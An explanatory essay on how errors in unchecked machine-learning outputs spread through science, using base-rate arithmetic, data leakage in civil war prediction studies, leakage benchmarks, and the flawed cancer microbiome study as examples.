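# How errors spread when scientific fields rely on AI outputs they cannot check

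## Why scientists use AI outputs they do not check

Researchers in many fields now build on the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI). Biologists plan experiments around predicted protein structures, social scientists count labels that a model assigned to texts, and researchers across fields run code that a chatbot wrote. Much of this work is machine-learning-based science, meaning research that uses a trained model's performance or output as evidence for a scientific claim.

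An upstream output is an AI result that other researchers take as given, and a downstream study is one that uses it as input. Many downstream studies may use the same upstream output without ever testing it, so an error in it can spread well beyond the paper where it first appeared.

### Trust before AI

Scientists relied on results they had not verified long before AI. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim without having any evidence for it, provided they have good reasons to believe that someone else has the evidence. These reasons concern the other person's training and inquiry, and do not strengthen the case for the claim itself.

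Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. The authors then split into five groups to analyze the data, and one group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Other physicists were even less able to check it. Hardwig says that scientists repeat an experiment only when it is important and seems "fishy", and that most footnotes citing earlier work are appeals to authority.

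Hardwig required that a chain of such appeals end with someone who has the evidence. Computers made that requirement harder to meet. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every element of it that bears on whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if that person could not possibly know them all. Most computer simulations are essentially opaque to everyone, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, review arguments that the same is true of deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI.

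A result can be reliable even if no one knows how the model reached it. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroid trails in the Hubble Space Telescope archive. First, 11,482 volunteers marked trails in the images. The scientists then trained a model on the volunteers' answers and ran it over the whole archive. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them by further analysis. They did not need to know how the model recognised a trail, because an expert could check the image. Without that check, the trails they could not confirm, nearly a third of the list, would also have gone into use.

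Philosophers disagree about whether trusting a model differs in any important way from trusting a person. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that collaborative science needs trust between people who can hold one another accountable, and that opaque AI does not fit this account. Ortmann replies in *Of opaque oracles* that dependence on AI poses no new problem of this kind, and offers the protein-structure model AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. Ortmann holds that established reliability is enough. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) also treats AlphaFold's untested predictions as scientific knowledge, and accepts that such knowledge can be strongly opaque.

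Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but argue that a scientific community also needs members who understand its results, because understanding lets people diagnose and correct failures. A human expert can answer questions and face consequences for a wrong answer. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, adds that an AI system has no reputation to lose, and that the explanation it gives on request may not match the process that produced the result.

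Where errors are concerned, much of this dispute depends on whether anyone has established that the model is reliable for the kind of case being studied. Often nobody has, and Ortmann's argument then does not protect a downstream study from the model's errors.

### What "cannot check" means

Checking an output means comparing it with ground truth, the answer from a trusted method such as an experiment or careful hand labelling. Developers make this comparison when they build a model. They train the model on one set of data, the training set, and then measure its performance on new cases, the test set. A benchmark is a test set that many groups share to compare their models.

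*Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for models that predict whether a crystal is stable. The training set comes from a database of about 154,000 known crystals, and the test set holds 215,488 others. The team removed 11,175 crystals from the test set that matched crystals in the database, to guard against data leakage, in which a model has information during testing that it would not have in real use. The ground truth is a slow quantum-mechanical calculation that materials scientists trust more than the models.

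Many models give each output a confidence score, which estimates how likely the output is to be right. The score can help a researcher decide what to check first, but it comes from the same model as the output, so it cannot replace comparison with ground truth.

Researchers who say they cannot check an AI output may mean that no test exists, that testing every output would cost too much, or that a test exists but nobody runs it.

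Some AI outputs in black hole imaging cannot be tested directly. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, collects data so sparse that many very different images fit them. Researchers trained a machine-learning method called PRIMO on 30,720 simulated snapshots and used it to produce an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 about twice as sharp as the original. Some of the added detail is finer than the telescopes can resolve, so there is no observation to compare it with. PRIMO has passed indirect tests, including one in which its developers trained it on noise patterns instead of simulated black holes and still recovered the right images. But Doboszewski and Elder point out that simulations of this type do not reproduce everything astronomers observe of the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, and a method trained on them could repeat their errors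 in its images. They would trust a machine-learning result in such a field only where independent methods agree on it.

The output of ordinary scientific software has long been difficult to check, too. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, found that 30% of the studies it covered reported trouble determining the correct output, mainly because scientists write programs to find answers that nobody yet knows or to perform very complex calculations. Scientists instead test programs on simplified data, compare results with measurements and use their professional judgment.

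Materials scientists can test any one candidate material, but there are too many to test them all. Riebesell and colleagues estimate that scientists have tested about 100,000 combinations of elements by experiment and simulated about 10 million, while more than 10 billion combinations of four elements are chemically plausible. Mo calls the distance between scientific output and the capacity to check it the "verification gap", and calculates that AI agents could widen it by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. It is more plausible that the gap will widen than that it will widen by this much, and the range deserves little weight. The calculation extrapolates from the length of the tasks that agents can complete, rather than the number of results that need checking, and assumes that human capacity stays fixed.

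Often, though, scientists could test an output but don't. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed researchers' written accounts of using AI to write code, mostly with language models, which are AI systems trained on text that produce text, code or labels on request. Each researcher described one recent task and how they judged the result. Of the 506 accounts that the team could classify, 52.8% mentioned running the code. Only 14 accounts, about 3%, mentioned a suite of automated tests, and 10, or 2%, mentioned review by another person. Running a program exposes crashes but may not expose a wrong formula that returns a plausible number.

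These figures probably understate the amount of checking, since people do not write down everything they do. Some work, such as a quick plot, also may not need a test suite. More worryingly, respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was associated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves, but had no reliable link with the methods they reported. By contrast, *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), a small study that recorded researchers thinking aloud as they worked, found that 11 of 15 participants repeatedly had to rebuild their trust in the tools by verifying their outputs.

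### How an error spreads

An error in an unchecked output can go through four stages: it enters, it passes review, other researchers reuse the output, and the error is either corrected or remains.

An error may enter through mistakes in the training data, through a flawed test that made a poor model look good, or through a user who applies a sound model to cases unlike those it was trained on. Peer reviewers then assess the written account, so they can object to a method that looks wrong, but they usually cannot see an error in a data file or in one of a million predictions.

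Warnings about an AI output tend to get lost when the output is reused. A prediction published with a confidence score may later appear without it in a database or footnote, and the next reader has no particular reason to doubt it. Correcting an error requires someone with both access to ground truth and a reason to check. Later studies that used the output must also be corrected, because withdrawing the original doesn't change them.

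The damage from reuse depends on the kind of error. Random errors tend to cancel over many cases. If a model mislabels some supportive speeches as hostile and about as many hostile speeches as supportive, the overall proportion of hostile speeches stays roughly right. Systematic errors lean one way and do not cancel, so a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Neither kind of error cancels when a researcher uses a single output.

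In other settings, random errors do more harm than systematic ones. Whether a crystal is stable depends on the difference between its energy and the energies of competing compounds. An error that shifts all of these energies equally cancels out when they are subtracted, but random errors remain. Riebesell and colleagues say this is why models that predict energies well have been much less useful for finding new stable materials than their low error rates would suggest.

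### An accurate tool and a list that is mostly wrong

Suppose a field has 10,000 candidate findings, such as possible links between genes and a disease, and 500 of them are true. A tool flags 80% of the true candidates and 5% of the false ones, which comes to 400 true candidates and 475 false ones. It correctly rejects the other 9,025 false candidates, so it is right in 9,425 of the 10,000 cases, or about 94%. But 475 of the 875 candidates it flags, or about 54%, are false.

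The two percentages differ because they are calculated over different groups of candidates. Most of the correct answers behind the 94% are rejections, but a downstream study includes only the 875 flagged candidates. A tool that rejected every candidate would be right 95% of the time without discovering anything.

*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) applies the same arithmetic to a medical screening test with the same two rates. When the condition affects 1% of people, 86% of the positive results are false. If *p* is the share of candidates that are true, *s* the share of true candidates that the tool flags, and *f* the share of false candidates that it flags, then the share of the list that is right is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When true findings are rare, *p* is small and false candidates make up most of the list, even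 if *f* is low. The table keeps the tool the same and changes only the number of true candidates.

| True candidates among 10,000 | Flagged | Flagged and wrong | Share of the list that is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,250 | 250 | 6% | 87.5% |
| 500 | 875 | 475 | 54% | 94.3% |
| 100 | 575 | 495 | 86% | 94.9% |

Overall accuracy rises as the list gets worse. A benchmark in which half the cases are true could therefore measure the tool correctly and still leave its users unprepared for a search in which one candidate in a hundred is true.

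In the December 2024 version of the crystal benchmark, the best of 13 models classified 94.1% of the test crystals correctly, but about 23% of those it marked as stable were unstable. Another model, M3GNet, classified 81% correctly, and most of the crystals it marked as stable were unstable. About 15% of the test crystals are stable. If only 5% were stable and the best model's error rates stayed the same, about half of the crystals it marked as stable would be unstable. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (2020) reported false positive rates of 25 to 38% and warned that results would be considerably worse in a real search for new materials than in the test.

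Researchers are more likely to be right if they use only a model's strongest predictions. Of the 10,000 crystals that the best model ranked as most stable, about 97% were stable, based on figures from Riebesell and colleagues. This approach works only if the ranking stays accurate on new data, which a benchmark cannot guarantee. Doboszewski and Elder cite a model that estimated the density of matter in the universe to within about 10% from the properties of a single simulated galaxy. When its developers tested it on galaxies from a different set of simulations, it could not make the estimate at all.

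## Leaky tests in civil war prediction and other fields

Data leakage makes a model look better in testing than it will be in use. Other researchers may then adopt the model, or the approach behind it, because of the inflated score. Civil war prediction is an unusually well-documented example because two computer scientists reran the original code and traced each error to its source.

### Four papers that favoured complex models

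Political scientists who forecast civil wars estimate a country's risk of war in a given year from facts such as its income, terrain and form of government. The field's older models use logistic regression, a statistical method that weights each fact and combines them into a risk. Between 2016 and 2019, four papers in leading political science journals reported that more complex models did better. Most of these models combine many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest trains its trees separately and pools their answers, while AdaBoost trains them in sequence, giving more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

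In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) checked whether complex models really predict civil war better than logistic regression. They found 124 papers, of which 15 predicted civil war and tested their models on separate data. Complete code and data were available for 12 of the 15. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12, the same four that reported an advantage for complex models. The overlap is probably not a coincidence, because leakage raises scores, and in this case it raised the scores of complex models most.

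Three of the four papers measured performance by AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which a war began than to a randomly chosen case in which none did. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The measure suits rare events, for which overall accuracy is misleading. In one test set, wars began in only 19 of 896 cases.

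The table gives the best complex model and the best logistic regression model in each paper, before and after Kapoor and Narayanan's corrections.

| Paper | Measure | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | AUC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
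| Wang (2019) | AUC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) | Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

Muchlinski and colleagues tested a random forest on data in which more than 95% of the values were missing, a fact their paper did not mention. They filled the gaps by imputation, which estimates missing values from those present. They mistakenly imputed the training and test sets together, which let information about the test cases' outcomes into the test.

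Colaresi and Mahmood made their own training and test sets from a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had already imputed. That imputation had covered both sets, so they inherited the leak. Wang reused the dataset in a comment criticising the 2016 paper, and also shuffled the years before splitting the data, so a model could be trained on later years and tested on earlier ones. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on years before 1988 and tested them on the rest, the best complex model had an AUC of 0.77 and the best logistic regression had 0.80.

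Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, whose paper was mainly about forecasting US Supreme Court decisions, gave their models variables that were proxies for the outcome. Some recorded whether other researchers had counted a war in that country and year. Others, such as the length of the war, had values only where a war had begun. Four more, including population and income per head, measured things that a war could change. The corrected models were slightly less accurate than a rule that predicts whatever happened the year before, which was right 97.5% of the time. That rule does well because the models in fact predicted whether a war was under way, and wars often last for years. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen had compared their models with a much weaker rule that always predicts peace, which was right 86.1% of the time.

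The corrected scores are too uncertain to show that logistic regression is the better method. The test sets for the first two papers contained only 19 and 29 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan found that nine of the twelve papers compared models without giving any measure of uncertainty. In one of the twelve, which had 11 outbreaks in its test set, the reported AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. They also caution that a test set missing 95% of its values is not a good one even after the leak is removed. Their reanalysis removes the evidence that complex models predict civil war better than logistic regression, but better data might still show an advantage.

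### How filled-in values gave away the outcome

An imputation program estimates missing values from patterns that link the variables in a dataset. Muchlinski and colleagues included the outcome, war or peace, among the variables the program could use. An estimate for a country's exports therefore depended partly on whether a war had started there, in the test set as well as the training set. Seventy of the 90 variables had no values in the test set, so the models had only these estimates for them.

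Kapoor and Narayanan show the effect on one variable, the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped heavily. The values the program filled in for the training data did not overlap at all, and those for peace fell within a narrow band. The peace cases in the test set clustered close to that band, so a model could classify cases as peace by whether their values lay inside it.

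This helped the random forest more than logistic regression. Logistic regression gives each variable a single weight, so a higher value either always raises the predicted risk or always lowers it, and the model cannot single out a middle range of values. The decision trees in a random forest can do this by splitting the values at two thresholds. The leak therefore raised the scores of both kinds of model and also created the gap between them that the papers reported as their finding.

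To illustrate the mechanism, Kapoor and Narayanan simulated 2,000 cases, half with war and half without. One variable was on average one standard deviation higher in the war cases, and even the best rule using only that variable would be right about 69% of the time. They deleted a share of the values, imputed them using the whole dataset, then trained a random forest on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Losing data should make prediction harder, but the measured accuracy rose as they deleted more, because the imputed values depended on the outcome.

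Much research on civil war tries to explain past conflicts, and researchers doing that work routinely fill in missing values across the whole dataset before they start the analysis. The same step is an error when the aim is to measure how well a model predicts new cases, so political scientists can easily make this mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan say nobody could have found any of the errors in the four papers by reading the text alone.

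### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly, as a misleading link between the inputs and the outcome, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The link is absent from the cases the scientific claim is about, so the test score is usually too high. They sort these errors into eight types in three groups.

A lack of clean separation between training and test data accounts for four types:

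- The researchers have no test set and score the model on the data it learned from.
- They prepare the training and test data together, as in the joint imputation above. Another example is copying rare cases to balance a dataset before splitting it, which can put copies of the same case on both sides.
- They choose the input variables by how well each one predicts the outcome in the whole dataset, test cases included.
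- The dataset contains duplicates, and the same case ends up in both sets. Something similar happens in enzyme prediction.

A separate type of leakage is the use of illegitimate features, meaning inputs that the model should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen's proxies for war are another example. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide this type further, because only someone who knows the subject can judge whether an input is legitimate.

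The remaining three types arise when the test set comes from the wrong population:

- In temporal leakage, a model that is supposed to predict the future trains on data from after the test cases, as in Wang's shuffled years.
- The training and test cases may depend on one another. A study of tissue images claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but used images of the same patients for training and testing.
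- The test set may be a biased sample. A study of autism diagnosis left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so made the task easier than it is in a clinic.

Earlier writers did not count biased sampling as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan do, because it has the same cause and effect as the other types. They distinguish leakage from a failure to generalise. A model can have a valid score for one hospital and then do badly at another. This counts as leakage only if the researchers tested the model at the first hospital and claimed the score for both.

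### How common leakage is

Researchers in many fields have reviewed their own literature and found leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list of these reviews on the Princeton University website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. As of May 2024, the list included 41 reviews from 30 fields, which together identified 648 affected papers.

The figure of 648 can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many papers to divide it by. Only 20 of the 41 entries give the number of papers that the reviewers examined, and several entries are comments on a single paper. The list includes only reviews that found errors. Among the entries that give a total, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

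The count is also incomplete, so Kapoor and Narayanan call it a lower bound. Fields use different names for the same mistake, which made a systematic search impractical, and the count leaves out fields that nobody has reviewed. Most reviewers read the papers without running the code, so they would have missed errors like the ones in the civil war papers.

The count also depends on what each review treats as an error. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) first listed all 62 papers from a radiology review as affected, but the website now lists 16. The total fell from 329 papers in the 2022 version to 294 in the 2023 article, even though the article covered two more reviews.

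Law accounts for almost a quarter of the 648. Medvedeva and colleagues reviewed 171 papers in 2023, and the website lists 156 of them, or 91%, as affected. The problems included illegitimate features, temporal leakage and dependence between training and test cases. For example, a model that "predicts" a court's ruling from a document the court wrote after deciding the case would be using information that nobody has beforehand. The 91% describes one body of work in one field and should not be applied to machine-learning-based science in general.

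In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) audited a random sample of 101 experiments on predicting faulty software, from an estimated 1,585 or so published between 2019 and 2023. In 24 papers the researchers had not tested their models on separate data, and in seven more the auditors could not tell. Given the sample size, the true share without a separate test is probably between about 16% and 33%. This is only a minimum for leakage in the field, because the auditors checked whether a separate test existed, not whether it was sound.

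### How much leakage raises a score

A reader who finds leakage in a paper still does not know how wrong the result is. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much leakage changes results on 2,047 public datasets. Each dataset had a yes-or-no outcome, and the median size was about 1,900 rows. In each experiment, Roth ran a clean procedure and a version with one deliberate leak, using the same data, splits and random seed, and recorded the difference in AUC. Some experiments used only the datasets that were suitable for them.

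Preparing the training and test data together made almost no difference to the AUC. When Roth scaled all the data before splitting it, which put variables with different units on a common range, the average AUC changed by less than 0.001. This kind of leak did not raise the AUC by more than 0.005 in any of the nine reported tests.

Using the test set to choose what to report did much more harm. When Roth picked the best of ten models by their test scores, the AUC was 0.040 higher on average than for a model picked at random, and it rose in 92% of the datasets. Picking the best of ten random seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices) raised the AUC by 0.045. Every test score depends partly on luck, and picking the highest of ten favors lucky scores.

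Both figures need caution. The best of ten models may really be better than a random one, so part of the 0.040 is not an error. Roth attributes most of it to chance at typical dataset sizes, but the gap was still 0.039 in samples of 10,000 rows, where chance matters much less. A separate experiment on seeds found an increase of only 0.016 for random forests and none for logistic regression, which gives the same answer whatever the seed. The gain from choosing a seed had almost disappeared in samples of 10,000 rows. In samples of 50 rows, choosing a model added 0.115 and choosing a seed added 0.137, so this kind of leakage is most serious in fields with small datasets.

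In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran a smaller benchmark with a similar design. It compared clean and leaky versions of five procedures on eight datasets, with three types of model and five splits of each dataset, for a total of 600 pairs. One procedure, target encoding, replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the cases in it. Sharma applied it to an invented category unrelated to the outcome, so any gain had to come from the leak.

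| Leak | Change in AUC, Roth | Change in AUC, Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling all the data together | less than 0.001 either way | −0.0001 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | not reported | −0.001 |
| Target encoding on all the data | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Choosing input variables on all the data | +0.018, where variables were many relative to rows | +0.019 |
| Copying test cases into the training set | depends strongly on the model | +0.015 |
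| Choosing the best of ten models by test score | +0.040 | not tested |
| Choosing the best of ten seeds | +0.045 | not tested |

The two sets of results agree well where they overlap, although Sharma's averages come from only eight datasets. On several of these, the clean AUC was already close to 1, so it had little room to rise. Sharma also added irrelevant variables to the data to study variable selection, so the figure for variable selection describes a stress test more than ordinary practice. Both authors found that copied test cases raised the scores of flexible models most. In Sharma's benchmark, they added 0.026 to the AUC for random forests and less than 0.007 for logistic regression.

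### Why joint preparation mattered so much in the civil war data

Roth and Sharma found that preparing training and test data together was nearly harmless, yet in the civil war papers it produced the main result. The difference is mostly whether the procedure used the outcome. Scaling and median imputation use only the inputs, and they calculate just one or two summary numbers for each variable. An average over 1,900 rows hardly changes when a fifth of them are left out. The imputation in the civil war data used the outcome to fill in individual missing values, and it created similar patterns in the training and test data.

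The amount of missing data made the inflation worse but cannot fully explain it. Sharma deleted 20% of the values before testing median imputation and found no inflation. Colaresi and Mahmood's test set was missing about the same share, 19%, yet the AUC of the best model fell from 0.91 to 0.75 when Kapoor and Narayanan imputed the training and test data separately.

Target encoding is a closer parallel, since it also uses the outcome to build an input. Sharma varied the size of the invented categories and found that the leak added 0.059 to the AUC when each contained about two cases, but only 0.006 when each contained about fifty. A test case's own outcome makes up roughly half of the average that the model receives as an input when the category has two cases, and about a fiftieth when it has fifty.

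How much an inflated score matters also depends on the claim. An engineer deciding whether a model is good enough to use can often ignore an error of 0.005. But Kaufman, Kraft and Sen reported an advantage over logistic regression of only 0.003, so an error of 0.005 could create or erase their whole finding.

Both benchmarks also leave out many of the difficulties of scientific data. Sharma shuffled all the cases at random and did not study data with a time order or several records from one person. Roth found in a separate experiment that random shuffling raised the AUC by an average of 0.023 in 14 datasets with a genuine time order. These results are therefore not enough to excuse joint preparation in a published study unless we know whether the procedure used the outcome and how much of the test data it filled in.

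### How leaked results spread

Leakage in the civil war papers spread most directly through the data. Two later papers reused the dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had imputed, so they contained both the leak and another problem: 777 rows were labeled as peace although the original data did not record whether a war had started. Kapoor and Narayanan could not find out why, because Muchlinski and colleagues had not shared their imputation code.

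An inflated score can also become the standard that later work must meet. Colaresi and Mahmood compared their random forest with the one from 2016 and reported an AUC of 0.91 against 0.89. After correction, the two models scored 0.75 and 0.73, both below the 0.79 of a logistic regression model from 2003. Before the correction, a researcher who tested a model properly and got 0.79 would have seemed far behind the field.

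The optimism also spreads to researchers who never touch the data. The number of political science papers that mention both civil war and machine learning rose sharply in the years before the reanalysis. The four papers cannot account for all of that growth, since machine learning was becoming more common in many fields at the time. But Kapoor and Narayanan warn of a feedback loop, and cite evidence that findings that fail to replicate are cited more often than those that do replicate.

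Other users of machine learning have safeguards that scientists often lack. In a prediction contest, an independent organiser keeps the test data from competitors, whereas a scientist usually has the whole dataset from the start. A company can try a model on a small scale and see whether it works, but when the score is the scientific result, researchers may never use the model and so may never see it fail.

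Two published critiques of the 2016 paper, one of them Wang's, also missed the error, though they identified other faults. Muchlinski and colleagues replied in 2019 with revised code, which still imputed the training and test data together. Kapoor and Narayanan found the leak by working through the code. They have since proposed a form on which authors explain why their results are free of each type of leakage, but readers can verify the answers only if they have the code and data. Three of the 15 civil war papers that met the search criteria did not share their code and data in full, so Kapoor and Narayanan could not check them in the same way.

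## The cancer microbiome finding and the studies built on it

The leak in the civil war data carried over into two later papers. More than a dozen cancer studies used data from one flawed source, some of them to predict how long patients would survive.

The source was a study of microbes in tumours. Some microbes cause cancer, such as human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach cancer. It was much less clear whether most tumours contain a microbiome, meaning a community of microbes. Poore and colleagues looked for one in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large US archive of DNA and RNA sequences from patients' tumours, blood and healthy tissue. The archive is meant for studying human genes, but sequencing also picks up DNA from any microbes in a sample.

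In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, published in *Nature* in 2020, Poore and colleagues analysed 17,625 samples from 33 types of cancer and reported a distinctive microbial signature in 32 of those types. They trained classifiers to tell each type of cancer from all the others, and most were 95 to 100% accurate. Other classifiers identified 20 types of cancer from microbial DNA in patients' blood, which suggested a new kind of blood test. According to Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn papers, the study was key to the formation of the start-up Micronoma.

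### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Some of the classifiers relied on microbes that made no sense in a human tumour, including species that live in the ocean or in extreme environments. This led Gihawi, Ge and colleagues to re-examine the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), and they found two errors.

The first error came from how Poore and colleagues separated microbial DNA from human DNA. A sequencing machine produces short fragments called reads. TCGA had already compared each read with a reference copy of the human genome, and Poore and colleagues kept the reads that did not match. But many human reads also fail to match. When Gihawi and colleagues checked the leftover reads from three types of cancer against a newer, more complete human genome, they found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample.

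Poore and colleagues then ran the leftover reads through Kraken, a program that looks for exact matches of at least 31 DNA letters between a read and the genomes in a database. Their database held about 60,000 microbial genomes. Many were unfinished drafts, and some drafts contained stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. When a human read matched one of these stretches, Kraken counted it as bacterial, because the database had no human genome for it to match instead.

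Even slight contamination can produce very large read counts. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that the stray human DNA usually consists of sequences repeated throughout the human genome. Tens or even hundreds of thousands of human reads from one sample can therefore match a single copy in a bacterial genome.

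Gihawi and colleagues reproduced the error in one bladder tumour. Poore and colleagues had reported 327,985 reads from the bacterium *Streptococcus* in it, but the reanalysis found one read. Gihawi and colleagues then compared the tumour's leftover reads with a database of 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes and no human genome. Kraken assigned about 1.43 million pairs of reads to *Streptococcus*, but 98.1% of these reads matched human DNA. Adding the human genome to the database cut the number of pairs assigned to *Streptococcus* to 10,792.

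The table shows the average number of reads per sample for the three groups of bacteria that Poore and colleagues reported as most abundant. The bladder figures come from Gihawi and colleagues. Ge and colleagues later made the same comparison for 4,550 samples from 25 types of cancer.

| Bacteria | Bladder samples, published | Bladder samples, reanalysed | 4,550 samples, published | 4,550 samples, reanalysed |
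|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 | 1,780,000 | 1,129 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 | 1,400,000 | 31 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 | 922,000 | 39 |

Ge and colleagues excluded entries with fewer than ten reads in both studies. Half of the remaining published counts were at least 56 times too high.

### Artificial values for each type of cancer

Inflated counts make bacteria look abundant but do not alone explain the classifiers' high accuracy. Gihawi and colleagues traced much of that accuracy to a second error, in normalisation, the step that puts measurements from different sources on a common scale. TCGA's samples came from many hospitals and sequencing centres, whose differences in handling and equipment leave traces in the data called batch effects. Poore and colleagues used a procedure called Voom-SNM to remove these traces, then trained the classifiers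 on the adjusted values.

The clearest example is *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects shrimp. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained reads from it, and that sample had two. All 79 tumour samples from adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, had a raw count of zero. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples in the dataset had a value that low. The virus became the most important input to the classifier for adrenocortical carcinoma in the version of the data from which Poore and colleagues had most strictly removed suspected contaminants.

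A rule based on this one number would find 71 of the 79 tumours and wrongly flag 77 other samples. It would classify 99.5% of all samples correctly, although slightly more than half of its flags would be wrong. A classifier could do better by combining many such values.

Gihawi and colleagues tested whether the normalised values alone were enough to tell cancers apart. They selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data could not distinguish one cancer from another. They then replaced the zeros with the normalised values for 66 groups of microbes in 12,803 tumours and ran Poore and colleagues' original code. The 32 resulting classifiers typically detected 94% of the tumours of their type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen had an AUC at least as high as the corresponding original classifier's.

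Gihawi and colleagues could not say exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong. Aaron Thomason suggested a cause in a comment below Retraction Watch's article. Poore and colleagues' code had marked 191 groups of microbes for removal because they had so few reads, but 58 of them, including *Hepandensovirus*, stayed in the data. Thomason posted scripts that identify the 58, but he only inferred that they had disrupted the normalisation.

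### Why held-out tests missed the error

Poore and colleagues' classifiers performed well on samples held out of training. This test could not expose the error because the team had normalised the data before splitting them. Adrenocortical tumours in both the training and test sets carried the same artificial value, so a classifier that learned this value in training could use it again on the test set. A held-out test measures whether a pattern recurs in data prepared the same way, so it cannot distinguish a pattern that came from the patients from one that the preparation introduced.

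Roth and Sharma found that scaling training and test data together was nearly harmless on ordinary datasets. It can do more damage when the batches differ in how often the outcome occurs. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates this with 240 simulated cases in four batches. The share of positive cases rose from 25% in the first batch to 75% in the last, and average input values also differed between batches. Scaling all the cases together gave an accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 82.5% when the scaling used only the training cases, even though the scaling never used the outcome. The gap is 14 cases in one small simulation, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

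Studies that pool data from several hospitals are especially prone to this problem. *fastml* (2026), which presents software meant to prevent such leaks, describes batch correction before the split as a particularly common failure in these studies.

### The authors' defence

The original team replied in the journal *Oncogene* in February 2024. Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, argued that their conclusion was correct even if newer methods gave lower counts. (Sepich-Poore had published the 2020 paper under the name Poore.)

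They replied to the first error by arguing that contamination was rare. They found human DNA in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes in their database, about 1%, and removing every group of microbes that included an affected genome made little difference to the classifiers. They attributed the lower counts in the reanalysis to the newer human reference genome, which did not exist when they did their work.

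That is a reasonable answer to a charge of carelessness, but it does not make the counts correct. If a better human reference removes the reads, the reads were human. The team's own estimate of the microbial share of all TCGA reads had already fallen from 2.5% in 2020 to 0.08% in a later study of fungi. The 1% figure is also compatible with large overcounts, because one repeated human sequence in a bacterial genome can match so many reads.

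On the second error, Sepich-Poore and colleagues pointed out that they had never given the normalisation procedure any information about cancer type. They also trained classifiers separately on data from each of several sequencing centres, so there were no differences between centres to correct. The classifiers did equally well on raw and normalised data, and relied on similar microbes. This is their best argument, because artificial values from the normalisation could not have helped a classifier trained on the raw counts.

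But a classifier can also do well on raw counts by identifying where a sample came from. In *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025) tried to predict cancer type without any microbial data. Using only the label for the site that supplied the tissue, they achieved a median AUC of 0.92 within individual centres. Tissue from different sites may carry different contaminants, so high accuracy within a centre is not good evidence that each cancer has its own microbes. Cancer type was even easier to predict from the details used for batch correction in the normalisation procedure, with a median AUC of 0.975. So although the procedure was never given the cancer type, its inputs could still have contained most of that information.

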